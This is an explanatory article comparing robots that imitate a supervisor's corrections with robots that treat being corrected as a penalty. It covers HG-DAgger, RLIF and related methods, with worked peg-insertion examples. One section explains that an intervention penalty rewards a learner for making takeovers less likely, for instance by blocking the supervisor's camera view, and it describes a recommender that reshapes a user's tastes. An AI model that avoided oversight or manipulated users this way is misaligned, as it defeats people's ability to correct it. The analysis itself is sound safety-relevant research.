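# Imitating a supervisor's corrections versus penalizing the fact of being corrected

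## What does a supervisor's correction tell a learner?

Learning from interventions is a way of training a machine while a person watches it work. The machine acts on its own until the person judges that something is going wrong and either stops the machine or temporarily takes over the controls. Engineers use this method mostly for robots and self-driving cars, where a half-trained system can do damage and an operator or safety driver is often present anyway.

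Every such event, called an *intervention*, produces two kinds of data. The *correction data* are the states and actions recorded while the person had control, and the *intervention signal* marks whether the person stepped in at each step. Some methods train the machine to copy the corrections. Others turn the signal into a penalty and train the machine to minimize it. A machine can reduce the penalty by doing its job better, but the penalty would also fall if the person found it harder to see what the machine was doing or to reach the controls. The choice of method therefore matters for how well people can oversee a machine as well as for how skilful it becomes.

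### An arm, a peg and a person with a mouse

In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm with seven joints learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole of matching shape, with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. A person watched and, when the arm went astray, took over using a 3D mouse, a controller for steering the arm in space. This setup is easy to describe in the basic terms of *reinforcement learning*, machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

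The *agent* is the program that moves the arm. At each time step, it receives a *state*, a description of the situation (here, roughly what the camera shows), and outputs an *action*, a small movement of the arm. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it. A *reward* is a number that grades a step, such as 1 when the peg drops into place and 0 otherwise. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

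Most methods count later rewards for less. They multiply each one by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and the total is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.81 to the return if it is the third reward. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) writes the return recursively, as the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. The *value* of a state is the return that a policy can expect from it.

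All this assumes that somebody can supply the reward. That is easy enough for the peg task. Luo and colleagues' second task was unfolding a piece of cloth, and they point out that it is very hard to write a program that computes a sensible reward for it. A person watching can still see that the arm is doing it badly. Much of the practical appeal of interventions is that a supervisor who could never write the reward formula can still teach the learner something.

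### When to step in, and what to do then

A person who intervenes makes two separable decisions, first when to take over and then what to do with the controls.

For the first decision, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, borrowed the term *gating function*. They trained a driving policy to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, and in the real test vehicle the human expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Their gate, g, equals 1 whenever the car is outside the set of states that the expert considers safe, and 0 otherwise. The second decision comes from a policy like any other, except that a human carries it out. This is the *corrective policy*, π_h. Together the two determine what the machine actually does:

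π′(a | s) = g(s) · π_h(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the machine's policy picks action a in state s. The policy controls the machine while g is 0, and the person controls it while g is 1.

Researchers disagree about what makes a supervisor step in. Kelly and colleagues treat the decision as depending on the state alone. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, model it as a probability that depends on both the state and the action the machine has just chosen. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, argue that even this is too narrow. They had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, recording about 200,000 steps. People took over once the robot had stopped making progress over the last several steps, and the quality of its latest action hardly distinguished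 those moments from the rest. Eight people and a simulated robot are limited evidence about supervisors in general, but tests with an artificial supervisor built on this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people.

However, the study found that the corrections themselves were worse than the actions a well-trained reference policy would take in the same states, and that they often brought the task no closer to success. Luo and colleagues had started from a similar suspicion, that noticing a mistake is easier than fixing it. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The timing shows that something had already gone wrong, but the braking is a poor action to imitate because a good driver would never have got into that position. The engineering case for learning from the intervention signal is that a person's sense of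 when to step in may deserve more trust than what the person does next.

An emergency stop involves only the first decision, whether to intervene. Pronovost and colleagues study this case, in which the supervisor presses a button and the run ends. The machine learns that something should not continue, but not what should replace it. A demonstration that a person gives before the robot has moved is the reverse case, since it shows the robot what to do but involves no decision to intervene.

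Some systems also let the machine determine when intervention happens. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own function to decide when to ask for help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by using a second learning program to time the intervention, choose the corrective action and return control, with human takeover as a backup.

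### Five steps in the log

Suppose a person watches the arm for five steps and decides both when to take over and which actions to take. The policy chooses actions a₁ to a₃. At step 4, the person takes the mouse and chooses h₄, then h₅. The table shows the log beside what each kind of learner keeps.

| Step | In control | What happens | The imitator keeps | The penalty learner keeps (state, action, reward, next state) |
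|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | policy | the arm carries the peg towards the hole | nothing | (s₁, a₁, 0, s₂) |
| 2 | policy | the peg tilts | nothing | (s₂, a₂, 0, s₃) |
| 3 | policy | the arm presses the tilted peg against the rim | nothing | (s₃, a₃, −1, s₄) |
| 4 | person | the person lifts the peg clear | (s₄, h₄) | (s₄, h₄, 0, s₅) |
| 5 | person | the person straightens it above the hole | (s₅, h₅) | (s₅, h₅, 0, s₆) |

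The imitator follows the rule of Kelly and colleagues, who record labels only while the expert has control. It trains its policy to output h₄ in state s₄ and h₅ in state s₅ by minimizing a measure of the mismatch. This is called *interactive imitation learning*, or supervised training on actions that an expert supplies in states the learner itself reached. The imitator does not train on any of the arm's own three moves, including the bad one.

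The penalty learner follows the rule of Luo and colleagues. It keeps every transition and needs no reward from the task because it derives one from the intervention signal. The last action before the takeover gets −1, the *intervention penalty*, and every other action gets 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy that incurs the fewest penalties. Step 5 continues the intervention that began at step 4, so it adds no second penalty. The dataset also includes the person's two moves, but they get the same 0 as the arm's harmless first move, so the reward does not favor copying them.

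With γ = 0.9, the return in this log is −0.81 from step 1, −0.9 from step 2, −1 from step 3 and 0 from step 4.

Marking only step 3 is a convention. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a penalty over several transitions before the takeover (three, in its illustration), with the largest share on the last one because the role of earlier actions in the trouble is less certain. In the log above, steps 1 and 2 would then carry smaller penalties. If Teegavarapu and colleagues are right that people wait for a stall, the real fault will often lie some way before the takeover, which is a reason to spread the penalty in some way. With an emergency stop instead of a takeover, the log would end after step 3, the imitator's column would be empty, and the penalty learner would lose only two rows of zeros.

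The same five steps give the two learners different information. The imitator's data pair a state with the action to take there, while the penalty scores an action the arm has already taken, and the algorithm must find a better one.

The penalty learner's dataset also combines moves chosen by the arm's policy, in the first three rows, with moves chosen by the person, in the last two. Not every algorithm can use such a mixture. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy the agent is carrying out, including its exploratory moves, so they cannot easily use moves that somebody else chose. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives SARSA as an example. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn about one policy while another picks the actions. They can therefore learn from the person's moves and old logs as well, which is why Luo and colleagues chose an off-policy algorithm.

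### A property of the objective

A training objective has a *direct incentive to avoid oversight* if its score improves when interventions become less likely, even though the behaviour they would have corrected is unchanged. The term does not imply that the machine has a motive for avoiding its supervisor.

If the supervisor glances away at step 4, nobody takes over, even though the arm has made the same three moves and the tilted peg is still against the rim. Step 3 then gets a reward of 0 instead of −1. If nobody steps in later either, the return from step 1 rises from −0.81 to 0. The penalty learner's objective improves even though the peg is no closer to the hole.

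An incentive implies neither a wish nor a plan in the agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* only if the learner actually does it. An incentive can therefore be present in a system that never acts on it. They also caution that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

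*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a recommender system learns to change a user's tastes, although its objective doesn't tell it to. The system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. The first time, he dislikes it and the system scores −100. The exposure changes his tastes, so each later showing scores +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total score always shows him the content, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

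Whether an objective leads to harm also depends on the environment. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, treat incentives as a joint product of the goal and the environment. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a test of whether the agent's decision can affect some variable and whether that variable in turn affects the agent's score. If the variable is whether the person takes over, an intervention penalty in the objective creates the second link, but the first depends on the setting. A robot arm that cannot affect the person's view, attention or mouse can prevent takeovers only by behaving in ways the person accepts. With the same objective, an arm that can block the person's camera feed could also prevent takeovers by doing so.

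Both columns of the table come from the same mouse correction of a tilted peg, and neither contains an instruction to avoid the supervisor. Why would one of them teach the learner to do so?

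## How does a learner imitate corrections, and what does it miss?

In the log of the peg task, the imitator keeps two pairs, (s₄, h₄) and (s₅, h₅). The simplest way to learn from such pairs is *behavioural cloning*, which treats control as a prediction problem: given the state, predict what the expert did. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. For N recorded pairs, it is

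L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(hᵢ | sᵢ)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy network. If the policy gives h₄ a probability of 0.5 and h₅ a probability of 0.8, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.46. It falls to 0 when the policy is certain to do what the person did. Whether the peg ends up in the hole does not enter the formula.

### Why small errors grow

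Basic cloning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are runs the expert controls from start to finish. Once the trained policy is in control, its own actions determine its next input. If the arm approaches at a slightly crooked angle, the camera image is unlike any in the demonstrations, so the policy's next prediction is worse and the arm drifts further from the situations the policy was trained on.

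Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. One factor of T counts the occasions for a mistake and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. A policy that never finds its way back after its first mistake, and pays 1 at every step from then on, would incur about 5. Doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple that figure.

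Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task and the program trains a clone. The clone then runs, and for every state it reaches the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there. The program adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains the next policy on the whole collection, and repeats. At the end it keeps whichever policy did best on a validation test. The dataset thus comes to include the learner's own bad positions, each with the expert's answer to it. The guarantee becomes

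J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy over all the states visited in training, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The important quantity is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff road, one wrong turn may send the car over the edge and add cost at every remaining step, so u is about as large as T and the extra cost again grows quadratically.

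A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), attributes part of the quadratic growth to older versions of cloning that only counted mistakes. It proves that plain cloning with the logarithmic loss given above also achieves linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, one policy serves for every time step, and the network can represent the expert. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage. But a person using a 3D mouse rarely acts the same way twice, and the paper also finds that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts vary their actions.

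The problem is worse for robots because their movements are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the physics are smooth and stable. If the physics may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this exponential growth. So for a robot arm, the case for collecting corrections in states the learner itself reaches does not depend on the T² result.

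### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is awkward for human experts, who have to say what they would do while something else is driving. Kelly and colleagues point out that drivers get no feedback from a car that doesn't respond to their steering. If control instead switches back and forth at random, the steering seems to lag, and people tend to overcorrect. Their alternative, *HG-DAgger* (for "human-gated"), gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it.

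1. The expert drives and the program records 10,000 actions, from which it trains the first policy by plain cloning.
2. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has left the safe states and takes the wheel.
3. For as long as the expert drives, the program records each observation together with the expert's action.
4. The expert steers back to safety and returns control to the policy.
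5. After about 2,000 new expert actions, the program adds them to the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything. There are five such rounds.

The decision to intervene affects this training only by determining which steps are kept. The program also trains several networks side by side and logs how much their outputs disagree at each takeover. It uses these logs to set a threshold for "doubt", which can flag risky states but does not change the policy. In simulation, the finished policy collided about twelve times as often when it started from states above that threshold.

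In tests on a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the policy trained by plain behavioral cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving for these differences to be statistically significant. They also report that the last round of training produced fewer corrections than planned because the policy was by then avoiding unsafe states without help.

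*Recova* (2026) gives a similar result for a robot learning to draw a mahjong tile. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of DAgger training and in none of seven in the fourth. These are very small samples, and the system also had automatic recovery skills that could end an episode without a person. Still, an imitator can evidently learn to need fewer interventions even though its loss does not include them. Because it learns by copying actions, its performance depends heavily on how good those actions are.

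### How good are the corrections?

Both bounds above measure the learner against J(π*), the expert's cost. They limit how much worse than the expert the learner can be, but the loss does not train it to be better. Cloning may average out a corrector's random mistakes over many examples, but it will reproduce a consistent one. The version of HG-DAgger that *ROVE* (2026) used for comparison on a humanoid robot treats every action a person takes during an intervention as a good example. The person may also see things that the robot's sensors do not detect, and then the learner cannot always reproduce even a correct decision.

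Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how HG-DAgger depends on the corrector's skill by replacing the person with automated correctors of known skill in simulation. When the corrector always succeeded at the task, HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods. Its performance fell as the correctors got worse, and the weakest correctors completed the task only 42 to 58% of the time.

Their study of eight human supervisors suggests where people fall on this scale. Each person supervised a simulated arm on all three tasks as it learned by reinforcement learning, which gave 24 training runs. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse that moved the gripper in three directions and opened or closed it. About a fifth of the recorded steps, some 40,000, came from interventions.

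To grade those steps, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with a *critic* that estimates the future reward after taking an action in a given state. Because the only reward came at the goal, the estimate is multiplied by the discount factor γ for each remaining step, so it can be converted into a number of steps. An action's score is the number of steps to the goal after taking it, divided by the number after taking the best available action, so the ideal score is 1.

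The corrections averaged 3.16 and ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, so people did worse when correcting the robot than when performing the task themselves. If the best action would leave the goal 20 steps away, a correction with the average score would leave it about 63 steps away. Over whole takeovers, 83.0% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% ended farther from the goal than they started.

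To be useful, a correction only has to improve on what the robot was about to do. The human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 69.9% of corrections for the most successful participant, but in only 51.8%, barely more than half, for the least successful.

The policy that the robot eventually learned also preferred different actions from the human corrections in the same states, and the critic rated those actions at least as highly. Both the people and the final policies completed the tasks about 70 to 80% of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the difference in actions mainly to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor cannot see which strategy the robot is halfway through, so a learner that strictly copies the person may mix two strategies that would each have worked alone.

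These findings may not generalize, because all eight participants already knew how to operate a robot remotely and each task had a fixed starting position and goal. The grades also depend on the accuracy of the critic, which is itself a trained network. One small movement can seldom triple the distance to the goal if every later movement is optimal, so the average of 3.16 may partly reflect errors in the critic's estimates.

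The finding that people step in when progress stalls needs more caution. The protocol called for participants to intervene when the robot's behaviour looked unsuccessful or was making insufficient progress, which partly accounts for the result. Stalled progress is also a weak predictor of any particular takeover. On held-out test data, the researchers' progress-based model caught 61% of the intervention steps, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were interventions. Flagging steps at random, at the rate at which people intervened, was right 8.4% of the time. The finding that corrections were of poor quality is better supported, since it held for every participant and every task.

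### Recovering without learning to avoid

Even perfect corrections can teach a learner to recover from a mistake without teaching it to avoid the mistake. In the peg log, the person lifts the peg clear of the rim and straightens it. A policy could tilt the peg and press it against the rim, then lift and straighten it, and still have a loss of 0 because it fits both recorded pairs exactly.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues made this point formally in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that a person lets the robot carry on while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. HG-DAgger trains only on what happens after the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. The theory can therefore guarantee that the learner will imitate recoveries well, but it sets no limit on how often the learner will need them.

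They also ran a test in which a one-tenth-scale car had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to make the turn without hitting anything after 223 expert samples, fewer than any other method they tested. But the finished policy wove through the corner, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which was mostly emergency swerves. A method that also learned from the timing of the interventions scored 0.0135.

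The amount of ordinary driving in the dataset probably matters a lot. The model car started from one demonstration run, whereas Kelly and colleagues' car had 10,000 demonstrated actions before the first takeover. HG-DAgger learns what normal driving looks like from those early demonstrations, and how to get back to it from the corrections. With almost no demonstrations, the learner has little to imitate besides the swerves.

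Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, measured recovery from failure separately from success from normal starting positions. They let a pretrained robot policy fail at simulated kitchen and study tasks, restored the simulator to moments around the start of each failure, and had a person take over and finish the task. After training to imitate 2,320 of these recoveries, the policy recovered on its own from new failures 29.4 percentage points more often than it did after an equal amount of further training on the original demonstrations. But from normal starting positions, the policy trained on recoveries succeeded 30.0 points less often than the pretrained policy.

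So the policy had failed to learn avoidance and had also lost some of its ability to do the task normally. Mixing the old demonstrations back in reduced the loss to 16.5 points but made recovery somewhat worse. Under a stricter time limit, the mixture barely helped, as the loss was 30.9 points with the demonstrations and 33.2 without. These results come from one operator and one starting policy, and Li and colleagues label the tests from normal starts as exploratory.

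One problem is that people usually correct a robot only after it has made an error. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators of a real robot arm a headset that showed the arm's planned movement in the workspace, so that they could take over before an expected error. Policies trained on corrections made after an error tended to perform recovery movements when there was nothing to recover from. Policies trained on the early corrections made about a tenth as many of these movements.

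Recovery is still worth learning, since *RaC* (2025) reports that training on runs in which a robot recovers from a failure and then completes the task improves performance on long tasks. It also finds that people who intervene as they like rarely strike a good balance between returning the robot to a familiar state and showing it how to continue. Its protocol therefore has the operator first return the robot to a familiar state, and ends the run after the intervention.

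Better timing and protocols change which human actions enter the dataset, but the dataset still excludes the arm's own moves. It also omits the fact that, in the peg log, the person let the first two of those moves pass and stepped in only after the third.

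## How does a learner treat being corrected as a cost?

The intervention penalty is based on which moves a person allows and when the person steps in. The timing can be informative even if the correction is poor, as with the safety driver who brakes too late. Luo and colleagues add that a learner may become better than the person correcting it by learning to avoid needing corrections.

### A forerunner on the sidewalk

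In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had already trained a robot on when a person intervened. A small wheeled robot drove along residential sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway, the person switched off its autonomy (a *disengagement*), steered it back and switched the autonomy on again. The data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements. From these data, a neural network learned to predict how likely a disengagement was at each coming step, given the camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot compared thousands of sequences, chose the one with the lowest total predicted likelihood of disengagement, carried out its first command and then planned again.

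On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar sidewalk, the robot travelled 87.5 metres on average before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy. It did this without a definition of a sidewalk or a reward for staying on one. This measure suits the method because the robot was minimizing nearly the same quantity. The robot chose only its heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still.

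Kahn and colleagues trained a third policy on the same data using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. The policy travelled only 2.0 metres. The penalty alone therefore doesn't ensure good performance, and much depends on the learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues later used almost the same reward with an algorithm better suited to a mixture of old and new data.

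### The training loop

Their method, RLIF, is short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback". Its loop resembles that of HG-DAgger, with a different training rule inside.

1. The program starts a dataset with a few demonstrations, five for each of the real robot tasks, and gives every step in them a reward of 0.
2. It trains the policy on the whole dataset by reinforcement learning.
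3. The policy runs while the person watches, and the program labels the transitions as in the peg log, with −1 just before a takeover and 0 elsewhere.
4. The program adds every transition to the dataset, including the person's own moves, and goes back to step 2.

Luo and colleagues did not have to modify the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, RLPD, which is an off-policy *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy, and training alternates between improving the critic's estimates and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Since the only rewards are 0 and −1, the critic in effect estimates how much intervention lies ahead.

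### How the penalty spreads backwards

In the five-step log of the peg task, the −1 belongs to step 3, when the arm pressed the tilted peg against the rim. But the peg had tilted at step 2, so a learner that only avoided the last move before a takeover would miss part of the problem. Passing a reward or penalty back to the earlier actions that led to it is called *credit assignment*. In outline, the critic does this by repeatedly applying the update

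Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s, r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0, that γ is 0.9, and that the policy would still make the arm's first three moves but need no further takeover after step 3.

| Pass through the data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
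|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Third | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

These are the returns given earlier for the same log, but the critic builds them from separate transitions. Its estimates can also change as the policy improves, because a′ is the action the policy would take now, which may differ from what the arm did in the log. Suppose the policy learns to lift the peg at step 3 instead of pressing, and the critic rates lifting at 0. The estimate for step 2 then rises from −0.9 to 0.9 × 0 = 0, because tilting the peg does no harm if the next move repairs it. If every move available at step 3 led to a takeover, the estimate for step 2 would stay at −0.9, and the policy would have to change its action at step 2 instead.

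The person's moves can help the policy find the better alternative. Lifting the peg clear at step 4 was not penalized, so the critic can learn to rate it above continuing to press. RLIF can adopt a good correction without being trained to copy it, and it can drop a bad one if the critic rates another action higher.

The experiments used a γ of 0.99, which spreads the penalty much further back than 0.9 would. The real arm acted ten times a second for at most 50 steps. A penalty of −1 on the 50th step counts as about −0.61 at the first step, compared with −0.006 if γ were 0.9.

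*Res-HIL* describes the alternative of spreading the penalty by hand. The transition i steps before the last autonomous one receives an extra reward of −λρⁱ, where λ sets the size of the penalty and ρ its rate of decay. With λ at 1 and ρ at 0.9, the three moves in the log would receive −0.81, −0.9 and −1. These figures match those in the table, but here they are rewards, so the critic passes them back again, and the return from step 1 becomes −0.81 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −2.43. Spreading the penalty by hand should bring the signal to early moves sooner, but step 1 keeps its share even if the policy later learns to repair the trouble at step 3. *Res-HIL* also combines the penalty with a reward for completing the task and limits the total penalty in episodes with many interventions so that the task reward still counts.

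### What the timing has to convey

None of this helps unless people step in at informative moments. To make that assumption precise, Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who has two separate abilities. A policy π_exp stands for how the supervisor acts, and a value function Q_ref stands for how the supervisor judges actions. The judgement may be much better than the acting. The chance of an intervention in state s is

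- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

where π is the robot's policy and δ is the supervisor's tolerance. The supervisor steps in when his or her own action would be better than the robot's by more than δ. With β at 0.95, the supervisor overlooks 5% of the bad actions and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones.

The theory compares how far RLIF and DAgger can fall short of the best possible policy:

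V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V* − V_DAgger ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy behind the supervisor's judgement. The quantity ε measures how often the learned policy chooses a different action from these policies. The RLIF bound is measured against the better of the supervisor's own policy and the reference policy, while the DAgger bound is measured against the supervisor's own policy alone.

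For example, let γ be 0.99 and let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 100. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference policy 98 and the supervisor's policy 90. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the last term is 5. RLIF can then fall short of the best policy by at most 2 + 5 = 7, and DAgger by at most 10 + 5 = 15.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. Their proof compares upper bounds on the two methods' losses, and the method with the smaller bound does not always have the smaller loss, though they give a two-action example in which both bounds are exact. The proof also requires β to be above 0.5, so that interventions coincide with bad actions more often than not, and assumes that training finds a policy with the fewest possible penalties.

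The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own policy would never deserve an intervention by the supervisor's own standard. Each of the supervisor's actions can then fall short of the reference policy's action by at most δ, and over a whole run these shortfalls can add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. The theory therefore covers a supervisor who judges somewhat better than he or she acts, but not a strict and excellent judge who acts very badly, which is the case that would favour RLIF most. Pronovost and colleagues make the related criticism that RLIF assumes a specific and highly informative way of intervening, and that it can fail when interventions provide little information about the task.

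### Simulated supervisors, good and bad

The experiments go well beyond what the theory covers. Luo and colleagues trained automated supervisors of varying skill and had them intervene in three simulated tasks: a robot hand with 24 joints turning a pen, a two-legged walker, and a one-legged hopper. Walker and hopper scores are scaled so that a reference expert scores 100, and a policy can score higher. Pen scores are success rates in per cent. "Value-based timing" means the intervention rule above, and "random timing" means that supervisors intervened at random steps.

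| Task | Supervisor's level | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker | about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | about 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker | about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
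| Hopper | about 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

HG-DAgger's score falls steeply as the supervisor's skill drops, whereas RLIF's barely changes on the walker and the hopper. With the 15% supervisor on the hopper, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger about 25. HG-DAgger won one comparison, scoring 112.7 when the best walker supervisor took control at random moments, for 85% of the time.

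In another walker test, Luo and colleagues varied how well the supervisor judged separately from how well the supervisor acted. The policy scored 102.9 with a supervisor who acted at the 20% level but judged at the 110% level. With one who acted at 110% and judged at 10%, it scored only 78.9, and its results varied enormously between runs. This is the most direct evidence that a supervisor's judgement can matter more than skill at acting. It also shows that the main results depend on very good judges, since all the walker scores in the table come from the 110% judge.

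The results with random timing are harder to interpret. On the pen task, RLIF lost at least half of its success rate when interventions were timed randomly, and with the weakest walker supervisor its score fell from 102.9 to 19.1. The timing clearly carries information in these cases. But with the 40% hopper supervisor, RLIF still scored 103.9 under random timing, even though the interventions then carried no information about which actions were bad.

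The initial data may be one reason. The simulated runs began with 10 to 50 trajectories from expert datasets, with a reward of 0 at every step. Random penalties can fall only on moves that the program records later. A critic could therefore learn to prefer moves that resemble the demonstrations, even if the interventions are random. Plain cloning, whose score did not depend on the intervening supervisor, already reached 64.8 on the hopper.

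The intervention rule gives another reason to suspect that the demonstrations helped. It compares the robot's action with the supervisor's own, so a robot that copied a bad supervisor exactly would be interrupted only by chance. The penalty therefore doesn't favor an excellent policy over a copy of the 15% supervisor. RLIF evidently found the excellent policy anyway, but the interventions alone can hardly explain why. The experiments show that RLIF can use a weak supervisor's interventions alongside good demonstrations, but not that it can learn the whole task from a weak supervisor.

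### A person in charge of the real arm

The tests on the real robot arm used a human supervisor and deliberately imperfect demonstrations, so neither a computed value function nor expert data could explain the arm's success. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 95% of trials. These are strong results for tasks with no programmed reward, but 20 trials leave some uncertainty, because a policy with a true success rate of 86% would complete 20 in a row about one time in twenty.

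A cooperative operator on a five-second task may also be unusually consistent. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks and asked them to mark when they would step in. Each operator watched every video five times. More than half of their interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, a third of a second, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. On Luo and colleagues' arm, a third of a second is about three actions. The spread is large, though people watching recordings may be less attentive than people supervising a live robot.

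Because the penalty spreads back to earlier actions, it partly compensates for a person reacting late. With γ at 0.99, an action three steps before the penalized one still receives 97% of the penalty. But if the person intervenes early one time and late another, the critic gets conflicting evidence about the same action, and an ordinary critic averages it.

Zhang and colleagues instead train a critic that predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action. The robot samples several actions from its policy and takes the one whose bad outcomes are mildest. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, their method reached success rates above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug. They think this was probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and the interventions came late or at the wrong moments. Their experiments rewarded task success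 as well as penalizing interventions, so they don't test the penalty in isolation.

### How large should the penalty be?

In RLIF, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best. Replacing −1 with −10 would multiply every return by ten and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If the learner also receives a reward for the task, the size matters because it sets the penalty's weight relative to that reward.

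Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, studied this trade-off with an automatic rule in place of a human supervisor. Their method has a backup policy μ, such as braking to a halt, and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the learner takes action a and the backup policy controls everything afterwards. The rule overrides the learner's proposed action if

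Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

The left-hand side is an *advantage*, the difference between the value of one action and the value of following a given policy, here measured in risk. If the proposed action carries a risk of 0.15 and the backup policy a risk of 0.02, the difference is 0.13, which exceeds the threshold η of 0.08 used in one experiment and would trigger the override. When the backup policy is just as dangerous, the rule leaves the learner in control because an override would not help. The rule also checks every proposed action, so the learner cannot lower its penalties by escaping observation, as it might with a human supervisor.

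When the rule overrides an action, the learner's record ends with a penalty, as if the run were over. The backup policy's moves never enter the training data. Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the finished policy when it runs without the rule. For a penalty of size R and task rewards between 0 and 1, they are

loss of performance ≤ (R + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε

risk ≤ risk with the rule active + ε/R

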